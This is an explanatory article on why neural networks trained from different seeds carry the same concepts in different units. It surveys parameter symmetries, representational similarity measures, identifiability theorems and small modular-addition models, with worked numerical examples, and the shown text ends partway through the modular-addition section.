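# Relative representation in neural networks: why the same concept is carried by different units in different training runs

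## What it means to say that a network's code is relative

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the brightness values of a photograph into scores for "cat", "dog" and "car". Its smallest part is the unit, or artificial neuron, which computes a single number. Units sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function σ. In the notation of *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023):

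a_i = σ(b_i + Σ_j w_ij a_j)

Here a_i is the unit's activation (its value on a given input), b_i is its bias, and w_ij is the weight it places on unit j. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and no bias therefore has activation 1 when its inputs are 2 and 3, and activation 0 when they are 1 and 3. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and the network's code, or representation, is the way these vectors stand for things.

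A program draws a network's starting weights at random, and training then adjusts them in many small steps. Each step tends to bring the network's outputs on some example data a little closer to the right answers. A training run is one complete training of a network from its starting weights. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Runs with different seeds often end with very different weights but very similar performance. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different starting weights, and all four scored between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent. Similar scores do not establish whether the networks are also alike internally.

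### Where a concept sits

In the simplest case, one unit carries one concept. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours examining individual units, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, they describe units that respond to curved boundaries at one particular angle, while neighbouring units respond to the other angles. They also describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which have no visible property in common. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

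In one of the same network's middle layers, a unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no unit dedicated to cars, and the information about them is spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. To tell from that layer whether the picture shows a car, one has to multiply the activations of several units by suitable weights and add the results. Such a weighted combination is called a direction because it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis for each unit. A single unit is the special case of an arrow along one axis. The set of all combinations of a few directions is a subspace, and a set of axes used to describe the activations is a basis. The units supply one basis among many. A concept's grouping is whatever carries it in a particular network, whether that is one unit, several units, or a direction across all of them.

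*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Units in the next layer compute weighted sums, so they can pick out a direction in a single step. The paper also describes superposition, in which a layer holds more concepts than it has units. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since each concept then looks slightly like some others.

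### The three claims of the thesis

The thesis of relative representation tries to explain why a concept's grouping differs from one training run to the next. It consists of three claims:

- Open assignment: the outside world does not fix which units carry which concept.
- Arbitrary start: the first assignments that a network makes in training are largely arbitrary.
- Later constraint: once the network has made those assignments, they constrain the ones that follow.

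These claims need separate evidence. A proof that two units can be swapped without changing the outputs supports open assignment, but it covers all possible networks and doesn't show which of them training reaches. The start could be arbitrary without constraining anything later, if the place of each concept were settled by a separate accident. Later learning could also be constrained by a start that wasn't arbitrary. Image classifiers reliably learn edge-like filters in their first layer, and later layers have to work with what those filters supply, but chance has little to do with the filters because photographs are full of edges.

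The textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that nothing distinguishes the units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) from one another. If they all started with equal weights, they would compute the same value and receive the same correction at every training step, so the layer would behave as if it had a single unit. Random starting weights usually prevent this, so chance has some influence on what each unit learns. It is harder to tell whether chance determines only which unit detects cats or also whether any unit does.

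The background dates to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues hypothesized that simple connected units compute with distributed representations, in which many units together represent one thing, as Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) recount in *Not all solutions are created equal*. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Smolensky, also in 1986, with the point that concepts need not line up with single units. The phrase "relative representations" became familiar through a 2022 technique, published as *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, which describes an input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, or anchors. This technique, here called the anchor method, compares codes across runs, whereas the thesis of relative representation is a view about why the codes differ.

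### Cat, dog and car

Suppose network A has a layer with two units, so each of three inputs produces a pair of activations (x, y). Network B is network A with the two units swapped, so (x, y) becomes (y, x). Network C is network A with the plane rotated by 45 degrees, so (x, y) becomes ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1.41, 2.83) |
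| dog | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (0.71, 3.54) |
| car | (−1, 3) | (3, −1) | (−2.83, 1.41) |
| cat · dog | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| cat · car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog · car | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No activation in B or C equals its counterpart in A. The lower rows give the dot products, calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For cat and dog in network A, the dot product is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. The dot products and the lengths of the vectors are the same in all three networks, so the angles and distances between the vectors are too. This pattern of similarities and distances is the layer's relational structure, and some researchers hold that a concept's meaning lies in such relations to other concepts.

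In network A, a unit in the next layer can detect animals with the weights (1, 0), which produce 3 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for car. The same weights in network B produce 1, 2 and 3, so the unit responds most strongly to the car. The weights that produce 3, 3 and −1 are (0, 1) in B and (0.71, 0.71) in C. A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its outputs the same on every input. The swap that turns A into B is a symmetry if the next layer's weights are swapped to match.

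Braun and colleagues state the general rule for networks with two layers of weights and no function σ. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix Q, and the second layer's weights by the inverse of Q, leaves the network's output unchanged. (A matrix here is a table of numbers that mixes activations together, and it is invertible if another matrix can undo the mixing.) The second layer therefore has to fit the first, but this constrains only how the parts of a finished network relate to each other. Both layers could still have shifted together until the end of training. Later constraint, by contrast, requires that what becomes fixed early in training narrows what can become fixed afterwards.

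The turn that produces network C may not preserve dot products if the layer applies a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. After a ReLU, the car is (0, 3) in A, (3, 0) in B and (0, 1.41) in C, and the dot product of cat and car is 3 in A, 3 in B and 4 in C. Swapping units still preserves the dot products, but turning the code generally does not. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer of this kind has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture itself makes the unit axes special and somewhat favors codes in which concepts align with them. A turned code works as well as the original in word embeddings (the vectors with which a language model first encodes words) and in the residual stream (the running vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to), because neither has a privileged basis.

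A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with single units, but Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't. Single units can still be informative. Arora and colleagues found that the units in one type of transformer layer give as sparse a description of what a language model computes as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a long list. Researchers train these networks because they expected single units to be a poor guide.

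### Four senses of "the same code"

Two networks can have the same code in at least four senses, which run roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. Same units. Each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other with the same activations on the same inputs, ignoring the order in which the units come. A and B pass this test, and A and C fail it.
2. Same directions after matching. A single rigid turn or reflection carries each concept's direction in one network onto its direction in the other. A and C pass. The function that does the carrying is an alignment map.
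3. Same relational structure. The networks agree on which inputs resemble which, whatever the coordinates.
4. Same behaviour. The networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens in between.

If every dot product is the same in two networks, some rotation or reflection always matches them, so the middle two senses coincide in that ideal case. They differ in practice because tests of relational structure are usually looser. A common test checks only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. Dog can be the nearest neighbour of cat in both, but closer to it in one than in the other.

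Researchers disagree about how much freedom a matching should allow. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six families of changes that researchers have treated as making no difference, from reordering the units to turning, stretching and shifting the whole space. Suppose a network D doubles the first unit of network A, so that cat is (6, 1), dog (6, 2) and car (−2, 3). An animal detector with weights (0.5, 0) works exactly as before, but the dot products are now 38, −9 and −6. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued that such stretches should not count as differences, because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that stretches affect training, and that a measure which ignores them absurdly treats nearly any two codes as equivalent when a layer has more units than there are test inputs.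 The objection seems right for present purposes, because a test that almost every pair of networks passes cannot show whether the world fixed anything.

The four senses do not form a strict hierarchy. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden units on exclusive or, a small logic problem whose answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated relational structures. They then gave the networks more units than the problem needs. Larger networks that computed exactly the same function could still have nearly uncorrelated relational structures, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. Function and relational structure can vary separately because a unit whose outgoing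 weight is zero has no effect on the output, but its activations still count towards every dot product in the layer.

A good deal of disagreement in this field comes from mixing different senses of "the same", though the essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* may go too far in attributing most of it to this. For example, in 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on identical data for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned entirely different circuits. A circuit is a set of concept-carrying directions together with the weights that connect them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) replies that the sums entering the units of such networks have equivalent geometry. Whether this refutes the original finding depends on whether "the same" refers to the parts of the mechanism or to the shape of the code.

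### The case that the world fixes the code

The main opposing idea is the universality hypothesis, that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features (concepts as a network represents them) and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as an openly speculative claim. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that image classifiers of different designs repeatedly learned detectors for curves and a few other simple patterns. A strong version is that all networks trained on similar tasks and data by similar methods learn the *same* core features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, finds evidence only for a weak version, relying on *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on group composition, a generalisation of ordinary addition. The networks all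 learned circuits from a single family that the mathematics of the task describes completely, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family, in an arbitrary order.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that photographs and sentences are both traces of one underlying world, and that a network that models either kind of data well must end up modelling that world. They expect networks' codes to become more alike with scale, because fewer codes can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also had more similar codes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the related possibility that studying networks amounts to studying data, if the inside of a trained network mainly reflects the structure of its data. On this view, runs differ mostly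 because the networks are too small or have seen too little data.

Huh and colleagues define a code by its dot products, and by that standard networks A, B and C have the same code. Their hypothesis could therefore be entirely correct without overturning the thesis of open assignment. The world would fix the relational structure, and chance would determine which units carry it.

But a defender of universality can claim that networks share more than relational structure. Huh and colleagues also cite work that found individual units responding to the same patterns across a range of image models, and evidence that networks with the same architecture often reach the same region of weight space once their units are reordered. If this held generally, chance would determine only how the units are numbered. The thesis that a network's code is relative would then be true but trivial, and researchers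 could safely average over seeds, a practice that, as *Position* (2026) observes, already treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. The thesis has real content only if training runs differ in ways that renumbering cannot remove, such as which concepts share a unit, how a concept spreads over several units, or which of several workable circuits forms.

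## Proofs about what a network's behaviour leaves open and what it fixes

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different codes. Mathematics can establish how much the codes can differ, without anyone training a network. This matters for the claim of open assignment because, if equal behaviour forced equal codes, any two runs that learned a task perfectly would end with the same code.

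### Reordering, rescaling and flipping units

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. For an input x,

output(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

Here w_j stands for the incoming weights of unit j, b_j for its bias and v_j for its outgoing weights. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, or about 10^1166 for 512 units. A network with four such layers has about 10^4666 possible combinations of orders.

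A ReLU unit allows more. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α:

(w_j, b_j, v_j) → (αw_j, αb_j, v_j/α)

A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 has activation 1 when its inputs are 2 and 3. Doubling the weights to 4 and −2 doubles the activation to 2, and halving the outgoing weights then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The same holds for any positive scaling factor α, so every ReLU unit has a continuous range of equivalent settings.

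The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, doesn't allow this rescaling. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A unit whose activation was 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for cars then has −0.8 for cats and 0.8 for cars. With n units, there are 2^n ways to choose which ones to flip.

A defender of universality can accept all of this. The unit has a new number, strength or sign, but it still distinguishes cats from cars. It would be more serious if a layer could mix its units together. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which mixtures an activation function σ permits. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B with

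σ(Az) = Bσ(z)

When such a B exists, the next layer can undo the mixing by adjusting its weights. Without σ, every invertible matrix qualifies. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, only reorderings qualify, and with ReLU, only reorderings and positive rescalings do. *Relative Representations* (2024) extends the pattern to GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, for which every qualifying matrix is a reordering combined with a rescaling of individual units.

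The activation function thus breaks every symmetry that would mix one unit with another. Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse for ReLU. If every remaining symmetry maps a finite set of directions onto itself, those directions are the axes of the units, up to sign. The symmetries alone therefore determine the units' axes, which gives "privileged basis" an exact meaning.

It doesn't follow that concepts line up with the units, which Godfrey and colleagues tested separately. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they counted how many directions matched a nameable visual concept, starting from the unit axes and then rotating away from them. The share that matched fell as they rotated, but it did not fall in two networks without an activation function at the layer tested. They speculate that this may justify the habit of studying single units, though only in layers with a suitable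 activation function.

### Turning the residual stream

A transformer's feed-forward units have an activation function, but its residual stream has none, and the symmetries there are much larger.

Most recent language models apply RMSNorm to the residual stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For network A's cat vector, (3, 1), the divisor is √5, or 2.24. Network C rotated that vector by 45 degrees to (1.41, 2.83), and the divisor is still 2.24, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The order of rotating and normalising therefore doesn't affect the result. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to prove that any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) can act on the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing its output, provided that the weights compensate. A rotation of a stream with 4,096 entries has about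 8.4 million independent angles.

The whole network has to compensate for the rotation, so no layer can be rotated by itself. *ARO* (2026) explains that every matrix that reads from the stream must undo the rotation, and every matrix that writes to it must apply the same rotation. RMSNorm must also scale all axes equally. In practice it usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, so *QuaRot* (2024) first absorbs these scales into the neighbouring weight matrices.

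Some transformers use LayerNorm instead, which subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so rotating before the subtraction can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0). Rotating first and then subtracting gives (−0.71, 0.71). *SliceGPT* avoids the problem by moving the subtraction into the adjacent weights, after which the network has the RMSNorm form.

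*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) can only reorder the feed-forward units, not rotate them, because their activation function acts on each unit separately.

The residual stream is the clearest case of a network's behaviour leaving open which units carry a concept. The architecture does not tie a concept to the same coordinate in two different runs, or to any single coordinate. Rotating the stream changes the coordinates but preserves every dot product, so the relations between representations stay the same.

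### Equal outputs with different similarities

Rescaling individual units changes the dot products, and other changes can alter them much more. Braun and colleagues took a linear network (one without σ) that had learned the place of several items in a hierarchy, and chose weights that kept the outputs correct but made the items' hidden vectors, drawn as points, form the shape of an elephant. They then took a network with 1,024 ReLU units that recognised handwritten digits, and changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class, though this is a looser requirement than keeping the exact outputs.

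An ordinary training run would not produce the elephant example. The examples show only that a code's relational structure can be almost anything without changing the network's behaviour. Theiss and colleagues worked out how that structure can vary in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

Their catalogue includes many symmetries besides the ones above. Two identical units can share the outgoing weight of one. Several identical units can have outgoing weights that add up to zero, so that together they contribute nothing. Two ReLU units that receive opposite inputs can combine into a linear function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Theiss and colleagues proved that all of these symmetries act on the hidden activations through just three operations and their reversals: adding, duplicating and scaling a feature, where a feature is the list of one unit's activations across a set of test inputs.

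The effect on similarities is easy to calculate. Write h_j for the feature of unit j. The similarity matrix, which is the table of dot products between the codes of all pairs of inputs, is a sum with one term per unit:

M = Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

Adding a feature adds a term, duplicating a feature counts its term twice, and scaling a feature by α multiplies its term by α².

### Six ways to solve exclusive or

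Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each with two ReLU units, on exclusive or. Each input is −1 or 1, and the right answer is yes when the inputs differ. In 296 runs the error fell almost to zero, and the solutions were of six types. Three types use only the difference between the inputs, u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and three use only their sum, s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

The two most common types have simple formulas:

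- ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 0.71 (83 runs)
- −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) + 0.71 (88 runs)

In the 83 runs, each unit responds to one of the two inputs whose answer is yes, and both units are silent when the answer is no. In the 88 runs, the units respond to the no inputs and are silent for the yes inputs. Reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn one arrangement into the other. The task doesn't favour either, since reversing the sign of one input exchanges all the yes and no answers. Across all six types, 140 runs used the difference and 156 used the sum. This small example supports the thesis because chance determined what the units stand for as well as how they are numbered.

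The other four types show how far similarities can diverge. Theiss and colleagues list exact weights, so one can calculate the activations. The "difference network" below has the units ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + 1.41), and its output is 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + 1.41) + 0.71. The "sum network" has the units ReLU(s + 1.41) and ReLU(s), and its output is ReLU(s + 1.41) − 2 ReLU(s) − 0.71.

| Input | Answer | Difference network | Sum network |
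|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | no | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | yes | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | yes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 1) | no | (0, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) |

Both networks output 0.71 for yes and −0.71 for no. The next table gives the dot products for each pair of inputs in these two networks and in two others. One is the mirror image of the difference network, which has −u in place of u and is another of the six types. The other is a version of the difference network with a third unit.

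| Pair of inputs | Difference | Mirrored difference | Sum | Difference with a third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −1), (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1), (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, 1), (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The correlation between the difference network and the sum network is −0.03. Their codes may differ because the networks compute different functions. They agree on the four inputs of the task, but at (0, 0), halfway between those inputs, the difference network outputs −0.71 and the sum network outputs 0.71.

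The mirrored network answers this objection. It gives the same output as the difference network everywhere in the square between the four inputs, yet the two networks' dot products have a correlation of −0.66. The network with a third unit matches the difference network's output everywhere, not only in the square. The extra unit copies ReLU(s + 1.41) from the sum network, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it does not affect the output. Adding it raises the correlation with the sum network from −0.03 to 0.69, and tripling its incoming weights raises the correlation to 0.99. By this measure, the difference network with the extra unit has nearly the same code as the sum network, although the two compute different functions.

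### Essential and auxiliary geometry

Theiss and colleagues split the similarity matrix into an essential part, which comes from features that the function requires, and an auxiliary part, which comes from units whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out. In the three-unit network, the auxiliary part accounts for all the resemblance to the sum network.

In a ReLU network, each unit bends the output along the line where its total input changes sign. A feature is essential if the function has a bend there, because some unit has to supply it, although that unit may be active on either side of the line. Theiss and colleagues proved that every network reachable from a given one by their symmetries keeps at least one unit for each of these bends. The result is stronger for tanh. Every larger equivalent network keeps all the features of the smallest one, though their scaling and sign may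 differ. This counts in favour of universality, because behaviour constrains what individual units respond to and much of the remaining freedom comes from spare units.

Large networks, however, have many spare units. As the hidden layer gets wider, the range of similarity scores that one function permits grows until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. When the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as it usually is with images, any function can have a similarity matrix whose correlation with any chosen reference is arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 test images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

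Similarities can vary even when a network has no idle units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four equally strong ReLU units that encode a compass direction. The units point in directions 90 degrees apart, and an offset φ sets where the first one points. The next layer can recover the compass direction exactly from a weighted sum at any offset, but the dot product between the codes for north and east is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 at an offset of 0 and 0.5 at 45 degrees. At an offset of 0, each compass point activates its own unit, while at 45 degrees it activates two units equally and shares one with each of its neighbours. Exact recovery of the direction therefore doesn't determine whether a concept is carried by one unit or two.

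### What the smallest weights restore

The freedom shrinks if one considers only the network with the smallest weights among those that compute the same function, as measured by the sum of the squared weights and biases. Rescaling a ReLU unit by α changes its share of this sum to

α²(‖w‖² + b²) + ‖v‖²/α²

which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing parts are equal. That fixes the scale of every unit that contributes to the output. Idle units add to the sum without helping the output, so their weights go to zero. Theiss and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a single similarity matrix is left, the same at every sufficient width, in which each essential feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. All six solutions of exclusive or meet the conditions.

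Braun and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for linear networks, and they found a practical reason why small activations and weights might matter. If random noise disturbs the weights, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the outgoing weights. The networks most robust to this noise therefore have a similarity matrix that the training data determine completely. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data don't fix the matrix in this way, because networks can do as well as possible on both with almost arbitrary hidden representations.

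It would be easy to read too much into the word "unique". Minimising the weights and minimising the activations lead to two different similarity matrices, even in linear networks, unless the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable. The result is also unique only for a given function. In exclusive or, the type whose units respond to yes inputs and the type whose units respond to no inputs have weights of exactly the same size, so a preference for small weights cannot choose between them. Nor does it settle the offset of the compass units, because the squared weights add up to 8 at every offset. (The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply there. The network as a whole computes a linear function, which has no bends.)

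Braun and colleagues note that their results are consistent with work finding that ordinary training tends towards solutions with small norms. But their theorems do not depend on any training method, so they cannot establish that a real training run gets close enough to the minimum norm for its code to be unique.

### Where equal outputs fix the code up to a linear map

For the last layer of many networks there is a much more restrictive theorem. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that choose among a set of possible answers with probabilities of the form

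p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the last hidden vector for the input x, with M entries, and g(y) is a vector for the answer y. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 typically have this form, with x as the text so far and y as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Many image classifiers also have this form.

Suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The proof compares two answers, y₁ and y₂. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both answers, so it cancels in their ratio:

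p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) = exp(f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)))

The two models have equal ratios. Taking logarithms gives

f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f′(x) · (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))

Each pair of answers supplies one such equation. Now choose M pairs, and write the M difference vectors of the original model as the columns of a matrix L and those of the second model as the columns of L′. The M equations become one:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

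If L and L′ are invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ. The matrix A depends only on the vectors for the answers, so the same A works for every input.

The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. This means that the answers must differ from one another in all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 answers. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand units in its last layer. A classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if its last layer has at most nine units.

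The theorem is consistent with the idle units of Theiss and colleagues, which can change a code without changing any output, because its diversity condition excludes them. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, every g(y) has a zero in that position, so the difference vectors cannot span all M dimensions and L has no inverse.

### What a linear map does not preserve

The map A can be any invertible matrix, and most invertible matrices distort angles and distances. Take the vectors of network A again: cat (3, 1), dog (3, 2) and car (−1, 3). Suppose that another network divides the first entry by 10 and adds a quarter of the original first entry to the second:

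| | Original code | Transformed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1.75) |
| dog | (3, 2) | (0.3, 2.75) |
| car | (−1, 3) | (−0.1, 2.75) |
| distance from dog to cat | 1 | 1 |
| distance from dog to car | 4.12 | 0.4 |

The nearest neighbour of dog is now car, but every output probability stays the same if the vectors g(y) change to match. The animal detector's weights change from (1, 0) in the original code to (10, 0), and it still produces 3, 3 and −1.

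So the theorem guarantees less than any form of "the same relational structure". If a concept can be read from one network's last layer with a weighted sum, it can be read from the other's with some weighted sum. Parallel differences stay parallel, so if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen" in one network, it does in the other. But the angle between two concepts may differ between the networks, and so may each concept's nearest neighbour. If independently trained networks agree on these as well, the reason must be something other than their equal behaviour, such as the training process or a preference for small weights.

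Kornblith and colleagues' objection to comparisons that allow every invertible linear map does not apply to the theorem, because a single map has to work for all inputs, and the inputs far outnumber the units. The theorem is a strong result about what a linear readout can recover but a weak one about similarity.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Separate runs never produce exactly equal probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether the theorem still holds when the probabilities differ slightly. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and is closely related to the quantity that classifiers and language models are trained to minimise. They proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small even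 when no linear map comes close to relating the codes.

In the construction, the vectors g(y) point in different directions and all have length ρ, and each f(x) lies nearest to the vector of its correct answer. A second model arranges the answers in a different order and moves each group of inputs along with its answer. As ρ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the same answers, so their outputs converge, but the arrangement of the groups stays different. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between their outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

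This can happen because the log-ratio proof relies on the ratio between the probabilities of every pair of answers, including absurd ones. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a billion, while another model has these reversed. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other, which is a large difference in the equation that determines A. But the swap adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, so training barely constrains these probabilities even though the proof depends on them.

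Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image classifiers whose last layer had only two entries. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was above 1.1, so this is weak evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, but it does show that networks can perform about equally well while arranging concepts differently.

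Other measures of closeness do guarantee similar codes. Nielsen and colleagues defined one that gives unlikely answers their full weight, and proved that if two networks are a distance ε apart, the dissimilarity of their codes is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), and their image classifiers were not that close. In a set of simpler tasks, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar codes, so greater width may make codes more similar even when ε is too large for the bound to be informative.

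A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), replaced this measure with a simpler one, the distance between the models' logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities). A small logit distance guarantees that the codes are related by a nearly linear map. A small KL divergence guarantees this too if no answer's probability is below some floor τ, but the squared logit distance can then be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least about 23 million.

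The same paper tested the difference by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". On a simple synthetic task, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Students that minimised the KL divergence had a canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, while students that matched its logits had 0.999. On pictures of birds, the teacher's last layer also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear readout from the KL students recovered these attributes barely better than chance, even though the students classified the birds well. The comparison is imperfect because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence on both tasks. But it shows that a student trained to copy a network's answers can lose concepts that were easy to read from that network's internal representation.

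### Which layers the theorems cover

These results concern different layers and rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Layer | Main assumptions | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues | Hidden layer with an activation function | Only symmetries built into the architecture; extra restrictions with residual connections | Order of units, and their scale with ReLU |
| *SliceGPT* | Residual stream | RMSNorm, with learned scales absorbed into the weights | One rotation or reflection of the whole stream |
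| Braun and colleagues | Hidden layer of a linear network | No activation function; hidden layer not a bottleneck | Almost any similarities |
| Theiss and colleagues | Hidden layer of a network with only one | Equal outputs for all inputs; only the symmetries in their catalogue | Added, duplicated and scaled features |
| Roeder and colleagues | Last layer before the output probabilities | Equal probabilities; diverse answers | An invertible linear map |
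| Nielsen and colleagues | Last layer before the output probabilities | Small KL divergence | More than a linear map |

Theiss and colleagues do not claim to list every way two networks can compute the same function, and they leave out changes that involve several layers at once. Roeder and colleagues place almost no restrictions on how a network computes f(x), so their theorem can apply to two models with different architectures, but it has no consequences for the layers between the input and f(x). Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to those layers as an open problem. These theorems do not rule out that two language models have identical outputs, and last layers that are equal up to a linear map, but middle layers with no simple relation to each other.

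## Small networks in which the first choice can be followed mathematically

The claims that a network's first choice is arbitrary and that its later choices are constrained are about training, which proofs about networks with equal outputs do not address. Testing these claims requires a task simple enough that researchers can track the weights mathematically from their random starting values. Most researchers have used modular addition.

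### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 = 1 because 8 is one more than 7. A network for this task takes two numbers, a and b, and has one output for each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the largest output.

Suppose that each number a sits on a circle at the angle 2πka/7, where k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. At frequency 2, each step from one number to the next covers two sevenths of the circle. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, so only three are really different. (For an odd modulus p, there are (p − 1)/2.) Whatever the frequency, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns make no difference. A network can therefore score each candidate c with the wave cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), which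 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right:

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

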